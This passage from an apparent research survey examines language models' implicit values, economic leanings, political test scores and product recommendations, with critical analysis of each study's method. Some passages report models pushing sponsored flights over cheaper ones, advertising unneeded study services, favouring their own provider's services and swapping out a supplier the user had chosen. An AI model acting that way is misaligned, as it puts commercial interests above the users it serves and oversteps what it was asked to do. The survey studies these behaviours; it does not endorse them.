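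In one task, respondents choose between buying a fruit basket for $50 at a local farmers' market and buying it for $45 at a chain store. Among human respondents, 76% bought from the market. Claude did so every time, and none of the other five models did so in more than 5% of runs.

This was one of 21 tasks, out of 30, on which all six models differed significantly from people. But Claude made the same choice as most people, while the other five nearly always made the opposite one. A hundred runs of one model are repeated answers from a single respondent, so they will often vary less than the answers of a hundred people, and this lower variation counts as a difference in the test.

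Matching the spread of human answers wouldn't necessarily help users either. If a model picked the market at random 76% of the time and the chain otherwise, it would make the same choice as a randomly chosen person about 64% of the time (0.76 × 0.76 for the market plus 0.24 × 0.24 for the chain). Claude always picks the market, so it would agree with 76% of people. Arunasalam and colleagues similarly think an assistant should learn what its particular user prefers, or ask, rather than reproduce the national average.

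Thrift alone does not seem to explain why five of the models would not pay 11% more for a fruit basket from a farmers' market, because the same five always paid 20% more for privacy. In that task, a battery cost $12.50 from a shop that sells its customers' data and $15.00 from one that doesn't. All six models chose the $15.00 battery every time, compared with 70% of people. The models were not told how much privacy or local trade was worth, so these choices reflect their implicit values fairly directly.

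Some other differences also concerned priorities. When dividing a maths class, people and GPT-4o usually mixed strong and weak students, while the other five models usually separated them by ability. When asked to make an email with a Quran quotation in its signature more professional, 46% of people kept the quotation. Gemini never kept it, and the GPT and Llama models nearly always did.

Other differences could have little to do with values. People added an average tip of 19.1% to a restaurant bill and GPT-3.5 added 9.0%, but GPT-3.5 is an old model, and its low tip may reflect poor arithmetic as much as a view about tipping. When asked which language a Spanish speaker should learn next, 56% of people suggested English, but no model did. The models may have assumed that someone writing to them in English already knew it.

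Rewording the tasks changed little in most cases, but reordering the options substantially changed the choices of all six models. Arunasalam and colleagues consider the three tasks that list options, including the fruit basket and battery tasks, highly sensitive to order. None of the orders they tried brought the models' choices close to people's, and the models also differed from people on the 19 tasks without ordered options. Still, the "at most 5%" result comes from one layout of the question, and it would be unwise to treat it as a measure of how much weight these models give farmers.

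The human figures also have a weakness, because the participants spent no money and could probably tell after a few tasks that the study was about their ethics. At a real market, fewer than 76% might pay the extra $5.

### Growth against connection

The tasks in the audit came from researchers, whereas *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used 5,728 dilemmas that people had posted to four advice forums on Reddit. An existing dataset had reduced each post to two options with their benefits and drawbacks. One woman, for example, was deciding whether to move to a city or stay in her small town.

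GPT-4o read each dilemma and named the core value behind each option. For the woman above, it gave "fulfillment" for moving and "stability" for staying. The researchers used Huang and colleagues' clustering method to group the 2,288 values into four: Exploration & Growth, Achievement & Impact, Security & Stability, and Benevolence & Connection. Then GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash read each post and its two options, but not the list of costs and benefits, and replied only "Option 1" or "Option 2".

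To summarize the choices, Chen and colleagues defined a winning rate. For two values *i* and *j*, the pairwise rate is

R*ij* = (times the model chose the option for *i*) / (dilemmas that set *i* against *j*).

A value's overall winning rate is the average of its three pairwise rates. Suppose a model picks growth over connection in 60% of the dilemmas between them, over security in 55%, and over achievement in 53%. Growth's overall winning rate is then (60% + 55% + 53%) / 3, or 56%. Each of the other three values counts equally, even if one appears in far more dilemmas.

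A win for one value is always a loss for another, so the four winning rates must average 0.5. The gaps that Chen and colleagues report between the values therefore imply roughly these rates:

| Model | Growth | Achievement | Security | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

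Connection came last for every model, significantly behind each of the other three values. Growth came first, though its lead over achievement was not significant for any model. These leanings are moderate, since even Gemini chose the option favoring connection in nearly four out of ten cases, averaged across comparisons with the other three values.

Growth was ahead of connection in all four forums. The numbers in brackets in the table below are p-values. A p-value is roughly the probability of seeing a gap this large if the model had no preference. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

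| Forum | Posts | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career advice | 1,760 | 0.181 (<0.001) | 0.205 (<0.001) | 0.239 (<0.001) |
| Friendship advice | 484 | 0.337 (<0.001) | 0.345 (0.01) | 0.325 (0.01) |
| Men's advice | 389 | 0.162 (0.036) | 0.141 (0.10) | 0.190 (0.01) |
| Women's advice | 3,095 | 0.069 (0.018) | 0.091 (0.002) | 0.130 (<0.001) |

Eleven of the twelve gaps are significant, all except DeepSeek's in the men's forum. But running twelve tests raises the chance that at least one gap appears significant by luck. A strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.004, and six gaps would pass, including all three for career advice. The evidence is therefore strongest for career questions like the nurse's. The women's forum supplied more than half of the posts and had the smallest gaps.

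### Is it really a preference for growth?

Reducing each option to one value is a serious simplification. If the nurse stays, she keeps a secure job and remains near her parents. GPT-4o would have to label that option either "security" or "family", and its choice would determine whether a recommendation to move counted as favoring another value over security or over connection. Two of the researchers accepted 92% of 800 such labels, but they were judging whether each label was appropriate, and either label would be appropriate for the nurse's option of staying.

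The posts themselves may also be unfavourable to connection, because people seldom ask strangers whether to keep a good friend. In the friendship forum, the most frequent conflict was between security and connection, and a typical choice might be whether to stay loyal to somebody who keeps causing harm. A model could give friendship a high value and still recommend leaving because this particular friendship seems harmful. That recommendation would reflect a judgment about the facts of the case more than a ranking of values, and the winning rate can't distinguish between the two.

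GPT-4o was both the labeller and one of the subjects. If it tends to label the options it prefers as "growth", then growth will win when GPT-4o chooses, whatever value it actually favours. It is somewhat reassuring that GPT-4o had the smallest overall gap between growth and connection, at 0.125 against 0.159 for DeepSeek and 0.199 for Gemini, since this circularity would be expected to make its gap especially large. But this doesn't rule out the problem, because the other models may prefer the same options, in which case the same labels would inflate their gaps too.

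The order of the options is less of a concern here than in the fruit basket task. When Chen and colleagues reversed it, about 92.5% of choices stayed the same.

The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of human answers to the same dilemmas. If Reddit users would also pick growth over connection at these rates, the models are giving conventional advice. There is some reason to expect this, because in the test by Huang, Qin and colleagues, which also drew on Reddit posts, the average person's choices followed almost the same pattern as the average model's. But that test used different values and options, so it can't replace a direct comparison. For now, the Reddit study supports the claim that three models lean toward growth in dilemmas as GPT-4o labels them, but not that they do so more than a human adviser would.

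A chatbot's value leanings could affect people who rely on it even if ordinary advice leans the same way. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that interacting with language models temporarily shifts people's priorities toward a personal focus, which is compatible with what Chen and colleagues found.

### Do short choices match long answers?

A chatbot would give the nurse several paragraphs, and an answer of "Option 1" may not predict what those paragraphs emphasize. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) compared the two kinds of answer in five small open models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and Olmo families, testing each as a base model and after post-training.

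For the short answers, the models chose between two actions in each of 1,360 everyday dilemmas. Each action was linked to a set of values from a list of 301. Nair and Wang turned the choices into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for rating players in team video games. They treated the values behind each action as a team, and the team behind the chosen action won. Every value started with a rating of 25. In one example, a model chose an action backed by honesty, courage and integrity over one backed by compassion, empathy, sacrifice and consideration. Honesty rose to about 29.5 and compassion fell to about 20.6.

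For the long answers, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about the same dilemmas, with instructions to put the arguments for their most important values first. GPT-4o then identified the values in each argument. A value that first appeared in the second of ten arguments got a position of 0.2, and a low average position across all answers counted as a strong preference.

The rankings from short and long answers correlated only weakly, though post-training improved the match modestly. Among the long answers, a model's rankings from 10 and 20 arguments agreed better with each other than either did with its ranking from 5. The rankings were less consistent on public issues, such as crime and automation, than on everyday dilemmas.

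Some of the mismatch probably comes from the measurements. Winning a choice and appearing early in a list are different measures, and noise in either one lowers the correlation. When Nair and Wang generated Olmo's long answers repeatedly, the answers did not agree well even with one another. Because the models were told to order arguments by importance, the long answers are also partly a report of stated values, and few users would ask for advice that way. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and larger ones may be more consistent. The study doesn't show that the Reddit results fail to carry over to full written advice, but it is a good reason not to assume that they do.

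Long answers can also favour a side in ways that a one-word choice can't. In its short choices, Qwen ranked respect and trust well above avoiding conflict. Its long answer to a dilemma about a friend who stays over and helps himself to the food included arguments for both sides. But to the case for letting it go, which would avoid conflict, Qwen added that this approach was not fully in line with respect and trust.

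## Do models favour markets or government intervention?

Suppose the nurse takes the city job, finds that her rent is high, and asks a chatbot about rent control. The chatbot might predict that rent control would leave fewer flats to rent, which is a causal claim that evidence could disprove. It might also support or oppose rent control, which depends on facts but also on values, such as how much present tenants matter compared with future ones. Or it might treat her rent as a matter of personal spending and recommend a budgeting app without mentioning the tenants' association.

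People call all three of these "market-oriented", but a model can have one without the others. Someone can believe that a minimum wage eliminates some jobs and still support it for the sake of the workers who keep theirs. The economic axis of a political test often mixes beliefs with policy support, so experiments that separate the two are useful.

### What models expect policies to do

The largest test of beliefs compares models' answers with published research. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) started with 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals. Each finding consists of a treatment (such as a higher minimum wage), an outcome (such as employment) and the direction of the effect. A model reads a paragraph about the setting and predicts whether the treatment raised the outcome, lowered it, had no significant effect or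 had mixed effects.

For most findings, people with different economic outlooks would agree on the direction of the effect. They would all expect an oil price shock to raise inflation, for example. But they would disagree about a higher minimum wage. A market-oriented economist expects it to reduce hiring because labour costs more, while an intervention-oriented economist expects employment to hold up because workers have more to spend or find jobs that suit them better.

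To find such cases, Lee and colleagues asked four models, from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and Grok families, what sign each outlook would predict. The models' majority answers for the two outlooks differed on 1,056 findings, about a tenth of the total. The published result matched the intervention-oriented prediction in 507 of these, the market-oriented one in 371, and neither in 178.

The researchers then had 20 models predict the results. They defined the accuracy gap as

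accuracy on the 507 intervention-favouring findings − accuracy on the 371 market-favouring findings.

On average, the models were right 70.3% of the time when the finding favoured intervention and 59.8% of the time when it favoured markets, a gap of 10.5 points. Seventeen of the 20 models had a positive gap. These are some of the results (the last column is a separate measure of which way the wrong answers lean):

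| Model | Finding favours intervention | Finding favours markets | Accuracy gap | Error-direction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-8B | 75.5% | 55.3% | +20.3 | +16.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.5% | 48.2% | +17.2 | +6.3 |
| Grok 3-mini | 81.1% | 64.4% | +16.6 | +14.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% | +10.2 | +0.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 77.1% | 75.5% | +1.6 | −3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% | −0.4 | −7.3 |
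| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6% | 69.5% | −0.9 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% | −3.3 | −10.2 |

The three exceptions are Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. With this many findings, chance could move one model's gap by about six points either way, so these three probably have no gap rather than a market-oriented one. They are also among the newest models in the study. The developer alone doesn't explain the missing gap, since Claude Haiku 4.5, also made by Anthropic, had one of 12.8 points.

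The gap also depended on the subject. It was 20.2 points for healthcare and 14.7 for welfare and redistribution, but only 1.0 for trade. A general tendency to favour government intervention would presumably show up in trade too, but the trade figure is based on only 38 findings, too few to rule out a larger gap.

### Are the market-favouring findings just harder?

Difficulty seems to explain little of the gap, even if the findings that favour markets are more surprising or more technical. Lee and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate the difficulty of every finding from 1 to 5, then paired findings that favour markets with findings that favour intervention on the same topic and with the same rating, which left 352 on each side. The gap shrank only from 10.5 to 9.5 points, and the same 17 models still had one.

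GPT-5-mini rated how hard each finding was, but it was also one of the models tested, and it was given the correct sign when rating. If it treated pro-market results as implausible, it may have rated them as harder than they were. They would then be paired with intervention-favouring findings that really were hard, which should make the measured gap too small, so this bias doesn't explain the gap.

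A regression on all 878 findings gives a similar result. After adjusting for the model, the topic, the rated difficulty and whether the true sign was positive or negative, the odds of a correct prediction were about 50% higher when the finding favoured intervention. Rewording the prompt in five ways didn't remove the gap either.

The researchers also showed the models one related finding, with its result, before asking the question. They report that this neither reliably corrected the predictions nor removed the asymmetry. Examples that favoured markets made models slightly less likely to give the market-oriented answer when that answer was correct.

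However, the accuracy figures from this experiment are hard to reconcile with a persistent gap. Averaged over the 20 models, the gap was close to zero in all three conditions: about 1.6 points after an uncontested example, 1.1 after an example favouring intervention and −2.5 after one favouring markets. The experiment used different sets of findings from the main test, so the examples may have reduced the gap, or the gap may have been small on these findings even without examples. Repeating the test on the same findings, with and without an example, would show which explanation is right.

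### What would an unbiased model score?

The accuracy gap doesn't show what models answer when they are wrong. For this, Lee and colleagues defined an error-direction score:

100 × (wrong answers matching the intervention prediction − wrong answers matching the market prediction) / all wrong answers.

A score of +100 would mean every wrong answer was the one an intervention-oriented economist would give. The 13 closed models averaged +2.3 and the seven open ones averaged +7.3, and 15 of the 20 scored above zero.

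Zero is not neutral. When a finding favours intervention, the intervention prediction is the correct answer, so a wrong answer can only match the market prediction or neither. More findings favour intervention than favour markets, so models have more chances to make market-leaning errors than intervention-leaning ones.

Imagine a model that is wrong 30% of the time on both sides and always picks the opposite sign when it is wrong. It makes 0.30 × 507, or about 152, errors that lean toward markets, and 0.30 × 371, or about 111, that lean toward intervention. Its score is

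100 × (111 − 152) / (111 + 152) ≈ −15.5.

If some of its errors were "no effect" or "mixed" instead, the score would be closer to zero but still negative. So GPT-5.2's score of +0.8 looks balanced but leans toward intervention by this standard, and Claude Opus 4.6's −10.2 does not indicate a lean toward markets. The paired findings are simpler to compare because each side has the same number, which makes zero neutral. On those findings, 18 of the 20 models scored above zero.

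### Bias, or a good guess?

Equal accuracy on both sides is only one definition of unbiased. Among the 878 findings, 57.7% favour intervention, so a model that doesn't know the answer to a question might reasonably guess "intervention" a little more often.

This could account for most of the result. A hypothetical model might know the answer to 30% of the questions and guess the rest, choosing the intervention-oriented answer 57.7% of the time. It would be right on 70.4% of the intervention-favouring findings (30 + 0.577 × 70) and 59.6% of the market-favouring ones (30 + 0.423 × 70), close to the real averages of 70.3% and 59.8%. Its error-direction score would be almost exactly zero, compared with a real average of about +4. When the real models chose one of the two competing predictions, they chose intervention 59.5% of the time, slightly more than the findings justify.

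The match holds only on average, and it doesn't prove that models guess in this way. Qwen 3-8B leans much further than the base rate would explain, and Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't seem to use the base rate. Pairing the findings doesn't rule out guessing from base rates, because a model would apply what it had learned about economics to any set of questions. Comparing subfields would be a better test. If models have learned base rates, the gap should be largest in the subfields where published findings lean most heavily toward intervention.

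The 57.7% comes from published research. Lee and colleagues point out that journals may select which questions and results appear, so the published record may not match the true pattern of effects. A model that learned its base rate from a skewed literature would make skewed predictions even if it did not favour government over markets.

The labels are another reason for caution. Models generated the labels for what a market-oriented economist would expect. If they attributed cruder predictions to that side, its predictions would be wrong more often for reasons unrelated to markets. The labelling models were not given the results, but they were given the papers' titles, which sometimes reveal the results. Two economics professors reviewed 126 classifications and accepted 94% and 98% of them. However, they saw the labels first, and accepting a plausible label is easier than arriving at the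 same one independently.

So most of these models are less reliable when the evidence favours markets, which matters to anyone using them for policy analysis. It is much less certain that an ideological leaning causes this.

### Agreeing with market economists

Another benchmark produced the opposite result. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) gave 15 models 885 statements that the University of Chicago's Clark Center had put to panels of prominent economists since 2011. After adjustment for question content, 13 of the models agreed more readily with market-oriented economists than with interventionist ones.

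The leaning was stronger in the models' written reasons than in the answers they selected. Models almost never chose "strongly agree" (0.1% of the time, against 13.1% for the economists), so Gürdal and Torul compared the wording of each model's reasons with sample justifications for all five answers. This picks up some of the leaning that the cautious answers don't show. But the measure has its own sources of error, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the samples and another program judged the similarity.

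Both studies included GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Grok 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the conflict probably does not come only from testing different models. But the tasks were quite different. In one, models were asked for the result of a particular study in a particular place, and in the other, for their view on a general statement, which often involves judging what is desirable. A model could agree with market-minded economists that price controls usually do harm and still expect a specific health programme to work. Until someone gives the same models both kinds of question about the same policies, it is hard to say that models have market-oriented or intervention-oriented beliefs in general.

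### Which policies do models support?

Direct evidence of support for markets or government intervention is weaker. *Left Leaning Models* (Chupilkin, 2025) used a conjoint experiment, in which models evaluated economic policies whose effects varied along several dimensions at once, to measure how much weight each effect carried. Unemployment, inequality, financial stability and environmental harm influenced the evaluations more than inflation or government debt did.

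People on the left often emphasize these priorities, which concern outcomes rather than how to achieve them. Somebody who cares most about unemployment might favour public works or lower payroll taxes, depending on which they think creates more jobs. The experiment therefore gives some evidence about the models' values but little about whether they prefer governments or markets as the means.

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), researchers in the US Federal Reserve system, had models decide how to divide money. Most favoured equal splits, and their estimated aversion to inequality was stronger than that of people in similar experiments. This preference is not very firm, because hiding the social context of the choice shifted models toward maximizing the payoff. Favouring equal splits in a game also doesn't necessarily imply support for government redistribution, just as a person who splits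 bills evenly can oppose higher taxes.

### Dividing a social budget

*Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gave models a task closer to real policy. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 were told to act as public policy experts and divide a national social budget, $390 billion for Spain or $1.2 trillion for Germany. The form had 12 areas and 72 lines, and the shares had to add up to 100%. Each model did this six times for each country.

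Compared with actual European spending, the models gave far less to pensions and far more to housing and employment. The last column below, added for this report, shows what each area would get if a model gave every line on the form the same amount.

| Area | Typical share in Europe | Average of the four models | Equal amount for every line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 40–45% | 14–15% | 6.9% |
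| Health | 25–30% | about 19% | 15.3% |
| Employment | 5–6% | about 11% | 9.7% |
| Housing | 1–3% | 8–9% | 9.7% |
| Family and children | 8–10% | about 6% | 8.3% |

In all five areas, the models' average is closer to the equal split than to real budgets. Pensions had only five budget lines and housing had seven, so a model that spread money fairly evenly would underfund pensions without having any view about old people. Even spreading can't fully explain the results, though, because Claude gave pensions 25.6% in Spain, with very little variation between runs, while GPT-4o gave them 7.9%.

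The comparison with real budgets is also uneven because the form included education, the environment and justice, which the European figures leave out. If those areas took 30% of a model's budget, a 15% share for pensions would be about 21% of the rest. That is still half the real share, and the same adjustment would make the excess for housing larger.

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest that models reflect what people talk about, such as the housing crisis, more than what governments spend money on. That seems plausible, but the prompts described housing problems in both countries, so a model that gave housing more than 2% may just have been responding to the request. Most pension spending also comes from commitments governments have already made to retired people, and the task as described did not require models to keep those commitments.

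These results don't show whether the models favour a larger or smaller state, because total spending was fixed, every option was public spending, and no model could return money to taxpayers or use private insurance. The study does show implicit priorities that would be a poor guide for a finance ministry.

### Socialist and capitalist articles

In *Through the LLM Looking Glass*, Kennedy, Imani and colleagues (2025) tested models' economic leanings by having them choose among articles they had written themselves. They gave seven small open models 1,048 economic news headlines. For each headline, a model wrote one article as a socialist journalist, one as a capitalist journalist and one with no assigned perspective. For example, under the headline "How to Focus in a Manic Market", the socialist article blamed a system built on speculation, while the capitalist one encouraged readers to look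 for opportunities in the chaos. The model then picked the article it preferred, without being told how the articles had been produced.

| Model | Socialist, out of two | Socialist, out of three | Capitalist, out of three | Neutral, out of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 67% | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| GLM-4 | 59% | 45% | 28% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 | 54% | 31% | 29% | 40% |
| Mistral's Ministral | 49% | 41% | 32% | 27% |
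| Phi-4 | 49% | 34% | 33% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 | 47% | 27% | 39% | 33% |
| Cohere's Command R7B | 45% | 26% | 34% | 40% |

When there were only two options, Qwen and GLM, the two Chinese models, chose the socialist article most often, and the other models were fairly evenly divided. When a neutral article was added, Qwen's share of socialist choices fell by nearly half, and Ministral, which had seemed balanced, favoured the socialist article by nine points. As with the value dilemmas, the result depends on whether a model has a neutral option.

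The method is appealingly simple because no outside judge has to decide what counts as bias, but a model may choose an article for its style. If Qwen writes livelier prose as a socialist, it could prefer those articles without agreeing with them. Ten human readers identified the intended perspective in 75% of 500 articles with words such as "socialism" masked, so the differences were usually noticeable but sometimes faint.

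Kennedy and colleagues think the Chinese models may reflect regional ideology, but their evidence comes from only two small models from 2024. In the budget study, the allocations of the Chinese model, DeepSeek, were most like those of an American model, Claude, with a correlation of 0.99 for Spain.

### Do models turn problems into purchases?

There has been plenty of discussion of commercial framing but almost no direct testing. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes GPT-3's outputs as favouring "market logic", autonomy and individual rights. This description is an interpretation of examples from a model that is now very old, and the clearest example is about gun control rather than commerce.

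Nearly all existing experiments start with someone who has already decided to buy something. Researchers could easily test whether models suggest buying in the first place. They could ask for help with back pain, loneliness or a child who is behind in reading, and count how often the answer suggests buying something before it suggests an exercise, a neighbour or the public library. They would also need people's answers for comparison, since human advisers recommend products too.

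*How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026), the largest of these studies, asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product and service. When asked to name a brand, the models usually gave the market leader. When they were asked for a recommendation and then for a single pick, their most common answer changed in 26 of the 42 categories, including from Chrome to Firefox, from WhatsApp to Signal, and from Nike to Brooks for running shoes.

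The models picked Firefox and Signal, which both come from non-profit organisations, so they have no general aversion to non-commercial options. But they also picked Aldi over Walmart, Hermès over Chanel and Chick-fil-A over McDonald's. Parikh describes the pattern as a preference for specialist, independent or good-value brands. This isn't obviously for or against markets, but it suggests that the models don't simply favour the biggest companies.

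Models fall back on famous names when nothing else distinguishes the products. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) showed three models one real skincare brand alongside nine invented ones, all with the same price, rating and description. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. But in a choice between two products, the unknown brand needed a rating advantage of less than a tenth of a star to win half the time. Across all the trials in which product details varied, ratings, prices and review counts explained 82.4% of the variation in rankings, and the brand explained 1.2%. Using a known name only as a tiebreaker is reasonable, and *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) notes that a preference for a brand may reflect a better product.

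The audit *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) used 117 shopping questions that real people had asked chatbots. When recommending a product, ChatGPT expressed a personal preference ("my pick") 79% of the time and Gemini 7%. This difference in salesmanship may well affect what people buy, but the audit can't show whether either chatbot brings up products when nobody asked.

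### When someone else is paying

Some experiments set a paid option against a cheaper or free one. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a user asked for a flight, and the model could recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Among recent models, rates ranged from 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus to 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A partial replication, *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), found a rate of 45% for GPT-4o, while the original results implied 71%.

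In another of Wu and colleagues' tests, a student asked for help with a maths problem that the model could solve by itself. All the models tried to solve it, but several also advertised a study service that the student no longer needed. Gemini 3 Pro did this 31% of the time.

These results are troubling. The company's instructions suggested, but didn't require, that the models favour the sponsoring airlines or promote the study services, so the models' choices show how they weigh a company's interests against a user's. The results don't show whether the models would favour commercial interests on their own, with no sponsor involved.

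Programming tasks provide better evidence, because models choose commercial services without being told to promote them. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from companies with their own software services on 20 coding tasks that could use various providers. Six of the ten favoured their own company's services significantly more than three models from unaffiliated developers did, by up to 18.8 percentage points. The difference reached 39.2 points when models worked as agents.

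An earlier study, *The Invisible Hand* (2025), found that models sometimes replaced a service that the user had already chosen. In one case, a user asked for help with a program that relied on Windows Speech Recognition to keep costs down, and the model wrote code that no longer used it, which could have left the user with a new supplier. This experiment is the closest of these to commercial framing, though it concerns a preference between suppliers more than a habit of looking for something to buy.

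Even in the fruit basket task, where five of six models chose a chain store over a farmers' market, the only options were two shops. Nobody seems to have measured how often chatbots suggest buying something for problems that need no purchase, such as the nurse's loneliness in a new city.

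## Do models lean left, and does the answer depend on the test?

When researchers give language models general political questionnaires, assistants such as ChatGPT nearly always score left of centre. How far left depends on the test, the wording and the language. In a Swiss study, the lean mostly disappeared when models voted on real proposals.

### The Political Compass

The best-known of these questionnaires is the Political Compass, an online quiz of 62 statements about subjects such as taxes, abortion and international law. Respondents choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. They receive a score from −10 to 10 on each of two axes, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian.

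The quiz's creators don't publish the scoring, so researchers have reconstructed it. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use a version in which 18 statements count toward the economic score, 43 toward the social score and one toward neither. Each answer has a weight, and

economic score = (sum of the 18 weights) / 8 + 0.38.

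The social score uses the same kind of formula with different constants.

In 2024, Rozado's *The Political Preferences of LLMs* gave 11 political tests to 24 chatbots, and most of them scored left of centre on most of the tests. His later *New results of state of the art LLMs* found the same leaning on four tests, although Grok 3 was closer to the centre. Lott, a television producer, runs the website Tracking AI, which gives chatbots the Political Compass every day. The blog post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* reports that every model except one release of Grok has scored left on both economic and social issues. Models from the same company can score far apart, with GPT-5.6 the farthest left and GPT-4o among the most moderate.

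A more careful test of the Political Compass came in July 2026 from Unslop.run, a small lab that builds tools for detecting AI-written text. *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники* (Antipov, 2026) describes the experiment, whose author warned that it was not fully rigorous. Sixteen models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, each took the standard quiz 30 times, then another 30 times with the statements reversed, so that "taxes on the rich are too high" became "taxes on the rich are not high enough". The lab also shuffled the questions.

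Fifteen models always scored in the left-libertarian quadrant, well away from its borders. Scores varied by only 0.2 to 1.2 points between repeated runs. Neither reversing nor shuffling the statements made much difference, so a habit of agreeing with whatever the test proposes can't explain the result.

Grok 4.5 was the exception. Its average was slightly left of centre, but that average hides a split between runs. In half of the runs its answers favoured free markets, and in the other half they were on the left, like those of the other models. Within each run its answers were consistent. If every statement had come in a fresh conversation, a model that varied between two outlooks would have given a mix of answers and scored near the middle in each run. The two clusters suggest that Grok's earlier answers were visible to it in the conversation, and that its later answers followed the outlook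 of the first ones.

Fifteen of the 16 models also described themselves as closer to the economic centre than their scores indicated. These descriptions may be wrong, as models' descriptions of themselves often are, but the quiz's zero is also not the middle of any real electorate. Unslop.run had no sample of human answers for comparison, so its results can't show how many voters are to the left or right of these models.

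Another problem is that the Political Compass's social axis seems to measure cultural progressivism more than attitudes to authority. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 26 models the Political Compass and two similar quizzes. The three economic scores were closely correlated (above 0.9). But the Political Compass's social score correlated strongly with another quiz's measure of cultural progressivism (0.72) and hardly at all with its measure of attitudes to authority (0.03). So a model scored as libertarian probably supports gay adoption, but may not object to a powerful state.

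Some statements also mix values with facts, as the European survey's climate question did. For example, all 16 models in the July test rejected the claim that nobody can be born gay, but a model could reject it based on the evidence alone.

### How much does the wording matter?

In "Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?" (2024), Röttger and colleagues showed that models' scores on the Political Compass test changed when the request was worded differently, and that models answered differently when they could write freely instead of picking an option.

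In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) tried to build a better measure. They added political statements from the World Values Survey, whose questions have a documented scientific basis, and analysed them separately. They wrote each statement in three versions: the original, a rewording and a political opposite. They combined these with ten ways of asking, from "Please give your opinion" to no introduction. Eleven models, all now old, answered mostly in free text, and a second program labelled each answer as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. The researchers discarded about a third of the answers because the labels were too uncertain.

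For each side of politics, they calculated

bias = share of that side's statements the model agrees with − share it disagrees with.

The overall score is (right bias − left bias) / 2, from −1 for completely left to +1 for completely right. Suppose a model agrees with 70% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, while it agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 60%. Its left bias is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, its right bias is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, and its overall score is −0.4. A model that agreed with everything would score zero, because its two biases would cancel out.

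No model was clearly on the right. GPT-4 was close to the centre and GPT-3.5 was well to the left, but even the most left-leaning models were only about halfway to the end of the scale. The Political Compass exaggerated GPT-3.5's lean and the cultural lean of several other models. The two sources ranked the models similarly, putting about 80% of pairs of models in the same order on cultural questions and about 86% on economic ones (rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.71).

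Faulborn and colleagues illustrate the effect of framing with two answers from GPT-3.5. The model agreed with a Political Compass statement that people who refuse to work shouldn't expect society's support, which counts as right-wing, and with a survey statement that government should do more to provide for everyone, which counts as left-wing. However, many voters hold both views, so these answers may reflect a moderate position more than an unstable one. They also go against the general pattern, since GPT-3.5 gave the more right-wing answer on the Political Compass.

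The study also compared base models with versions that had gone through instruction tuning, a kind of post-training. The base models in the Falcon, Llama and Mistral families averaged around zero, and the tuned versions were farther left in all three. An average near zero can come from contradictory answers rather than neutrality. One Llama base model seemed moderately left-wing when asked for its opinion and strongly right-wing when asked to "please respond".

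Sakhawat and colleagues found a similar economic shift in two newer Llama 3 models, though it was much greater in the larger one. Tuning moved the larger model's economic score on the Political Compass from −0.49 to −4.24, and the smaller model's from −0.62 to −0.99. On the social axis, both tuned models were less libertarian than their base versions.

The same study contains the main reply to Röttger and colleagues. The researchers gave seven models the quizzes with ten different introductions and measured how much of the variation in scores came from the model and how much from the introduction. The model accounted for 90% to 98%, depending on the axis, and the introduction for less than 2%. The second figure covers only effects that an introduction has on all the models alike, so it would miss much of the effect of an introduction that pushed one model left and another right. But such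 effects must also be limited, because everything other than the model accounts for at most 10% of the variation.

This is good evidence that differences between models are real, but weaker evidence that any one score is accurate, because only the introductions changed. The models still had to respond to the same statements by choosing from a list.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues reworded the statements by machine-translating them into German and back. In English, this moved the economic scores of four of their five models to the right by between 0.9 and 2.5 points. With the original wording, the five models' scores spanned only 1.4 points. The two versions ran in separate sessions, so other things may have contributed, but a shift of 2.5 points is too large to ignore when comparing scores from different studies. A shift of that size would still leave all five models left of centre.

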